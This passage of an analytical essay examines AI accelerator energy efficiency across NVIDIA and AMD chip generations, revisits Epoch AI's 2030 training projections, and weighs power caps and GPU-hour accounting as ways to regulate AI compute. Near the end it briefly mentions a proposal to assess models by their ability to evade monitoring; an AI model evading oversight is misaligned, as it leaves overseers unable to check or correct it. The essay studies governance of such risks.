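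Under a power cap, the power for one GB200 could instead run about 0.59 of a Rubin GPU, at a cost of $2.12 an hour. At 8 bits, that would deliver 10.4 petaFLOP/s instead of 5. The operator would pay at most 39 cents an hour for each additional petaFLOP/s, compared with 37 cents on a GB200. At 8 bits, replacing even a fairly new GB200 therefore looks affordable for anyone who found it worth buying. At 16 bits, the swap would reduce output by about 5%, so a developer who needed 16-bit arithmetic would keep the old chips.

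### Announced chips and AMD's target

NVIDIA's next chips are Rubin Ultra and then Feynman. NVIDIA planned to put Rubin Ultra in a new 144-GPU rack called Kyber (The Next Web, *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*). SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that problems with a large circuit board had delayed the rack from 2027 to 2028. NVIDIA had also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected, according to James (2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). NVIDIA responded that its roadmap was intact.

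The delay matters more for text generation than for peak efficiency, because text generation benefits from linking more GPUs. Lockwood notes that NVIDIA did not restate Kyber's power requirements when it showed a revised version in 2026, so Rubin Ultra's efficiency cannot be calculated reliably from the rack.

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, report plans for larger systems that span several racks, NVL576 for Rubin Ultra and NVL1152 for Feynman. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Feynman is a completely new architecture with chips stacked on top of each other and instructions that avoid moving numbers a calculation will skip. Both features should reduce the energy used to move data. Programmers will have to rewrite much of their low-level software for Feynman, as they did when Blackwell replaced Hopper, so its efficiency in practice will probably start well below what the hardware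 can achieve.

AMD aims to make its AI racks 20 times as energy-efficient in 2030 as in 2024, which requires efficiency to grow 65% a year. At the long-run rates of 34% to 40%, six years would bring only a 5.8- to 7.5-fold gain. AMD estimates a fourfold gain by mid-2026, compared with the threefold gain it had planned (Mitchell, 2026, *AMD says AI energy efficiency rises fourfold by 2026*). If the estimate is right, AMD needs another fivefold gain in about four years, or 50% a year.

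That estimate is weaker evidence than a benchmark. 快科技's *AMD加速冲刺2030年能效提升20倍目标* (2026), a Chinese news report, says AMD used its own measure of performance per watt and combined test results with simulations of unreleased hardware. AMD left out data from the MI455X, its newest accelerator. Neither report breaks the gain down by number format, so shorter formats may account for part of it.

AMD illustrates the target with a training job that took 570 racks in 2024 and would take about two in 2030, using a twentieth of the electricity. Each new rack would therefore do about 285 times as much work as an old one and use about 14 times as much power. An operator with a fixed power supply could do only 20 times as much work as before.

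A further fivefold gain by 2030 would also use up much of the remaining improvement that the industry's forecasts allow. If they allow only a 3- to 15-fold improvement, AMD could reach its target and then find further progress much harder.

### How Epoch AI's assumptions for 2030 have held up

Epoch AI made one of the most detailed projections when the H100 was still the leading chip. It asked whether training could keep growing 4-fold a year until 2030, and started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts for each GPU, including its share of everything else at the site, the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would be about 5,000 times larger, but three changes would reduce the power it needed:

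- Peak efficiency would rise 1.28-fold a year, for a fourfold gain by 2030.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, for a twofold gain.
- Training runs would last three times as long.

Together these give a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Under the same assumptions, if power stayed fixed at 27 megawatts, a cluster in 2030 could train a model with about 10²⁷ operations, 200 times fewer than the projected 2 × 10²⁹.

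Only the first of the three changes can continue for long. The move to 8 bits can happen only once. Epoch AI thought developers were unlikely to train a model for more than a year, because they would want to start again with better methods. Llama's run took 72 days, so extending it to a year would give only a factor of five.

The efficiency assumptions have so far been too cautious. Epoch AI expected better chips and 8-bit numbers to give an eightfold gain by 2030. Going from 16-bit arithmetic on an H100 to 8-bit arithmetic on Rubin had already raised peak efficiency 5.4-fold by 2026, or 2.4 of the expected three doublings. Efficiency at 8 bits rose 28% a year, exactly as assumed, but Rubin runs 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, whereas the study assumed it would run twice as fast. Developers who move to 4-bit training could gain more than the study allowed for.

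### What could change the rate

The end of precision gains would slow progress most for developers who have relied on them. A developer already training at 8 bits might improve efficiency another 1.1- to 1.5-fold by switching to 4-bit arithmetic, equal to 4 to 17 months of progress at 34% a year. After that, improvement would depend on transistors and chip design. The newest manufacturing processes alone improve efficiency by only about 10% to 20% a year. At 15% a year, a 100-fold gain would take 33 years.

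Designers could partly make up for this by giving efficiency priority over speed. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) observes that NVIDIA already markets Rubin on tokens per megawatt, which treats electricity as scarcer than silicon. But Rubin's highest power setting still favours speed. Running the chip at 1,800 watts instead of 2,300 would improve its 8-bit efficiency by 7% to 28%, equivalent to three to ten months of progress. Under a strict cap, customers would have reason to demand chips designed for even lower voltages, and they would need to buy more of them. This shift in priorities would speed up efficiency gains for a generation or two, after which they would return to their ordinary rate.

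AI could also speed up chip design. Forethought describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, which makes chip-printing machines. The better chips run more capable AI, which designs even better chips. If this doubled the pace of progress, efficiency would rise about 80% a year instead of 34%, and a 100-fold gain would take 8 years instead of 16.

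Forethought supports its case with argument rather than measurement, and deliberately sets aside human obstacles. Software can search through circuit layouts quickly, but engineers still have to manufacture test chips, develop new processes and build factories. Faster design also doesn't raise the limit. If conventional chips can become only ten times more efficient, doubling the pace of improvement would exhaust those gains in four years instead of eight, unless AI also made other kinds of hardware practical.

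### Limits set in megawatts

A government that wanted to restrict AI could limit the electrical power of data centres or training clusters. Such a limit is attractive because large grid connections, substations and cooling plants are difficult to hide, and an inspector could check a site's power without seeing what its computers were doing. But the same number of megawatts permits more computation every year as computation per watt rises.

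Suppose that when the H100 was new, a government had wanted to prevent training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. With 16-bit arithmetic, 30% utilisation and an overhead of 2.5, an H100 cluster needs about 67 megawatts to do that many operations in 100 days, so the government might have limited clusters to that power. The same 67 megawatts of Rubin GPUs working at 8 bits could do 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, or 2 × 10²⁷ in a year. About 12 megawatts of these GPUs could do the original 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

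The government would have to cut the limit by 25% a year to hold computation constant while efficiency rises by 34% a year. A limit of 67 megawatts would fall to 50 after one year and to 3.6 after ten. Any fixed schedule would soon be wrong, because progress varies between chip generations and number formats. A regulator could instead recalculate the limit each year from the efficiency of the best chips on sale, but it would need to know which number formats developers were using, and the limit would lose some of the simplicity that made megawatts attractive.

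Low limits on power are also harder to enforce, because a 12-megawatt cluster is small beside data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models. Since June 2026, the company has recommended regulating models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. On the assumptions above, a run of that size would take 100 days on about 216 Rubin GPUs, which fit in three racks and need a little over a megawatt. A power limit low enough to rule out such runs would also cover a great many ordinary data centres.

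backslashN sees the low figures for Claude as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring computation, because developers outside the monitored sites might need less of it than negotiators had assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. Better algorithms add to the problem. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to them, so the same number of operations also produces a better model each year, and a limit on megawatts restrains neither trend.

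Counting GPU-hours instead of megawatts can make the drift worse. A Rubin GPU can do 8.8 times as many 8-bit operations per hour as an H100, but only 2.7 times as many for the same energy. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload in GPU-hours, weighted by type of GPU. Their plan would limit the share of computation that goes to making models more capable, which a company in their example cuts from 66% to 20%.

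Limiting the share of computation used for research avoids choosing an absolute number, but the amount of research allowed still grows with the company's total computation. If the company's power were fixed and its efficiency rose by 34% a year, 20% of its computation would equal the original 66% after about four years, or after 16 months if its computation grew 2.5-fold a year. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal to judge models instead by their final capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much of the work of AI development they do. Those measures would not go out of date as chips improved, but they are harder to check than an electricity meter.

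A megawatt limit would still slow growth in computation substantially, though it would not stop it. With a fixed supply of power, computation would grow about 4-fold over five years on the chip trend, or 3-fold for a fleet that had been expanding rapidly. Over the same period, computation growing 2.5-fold a year would increase 98-fold, and at 5-fold a year, more than 3,000-fold.
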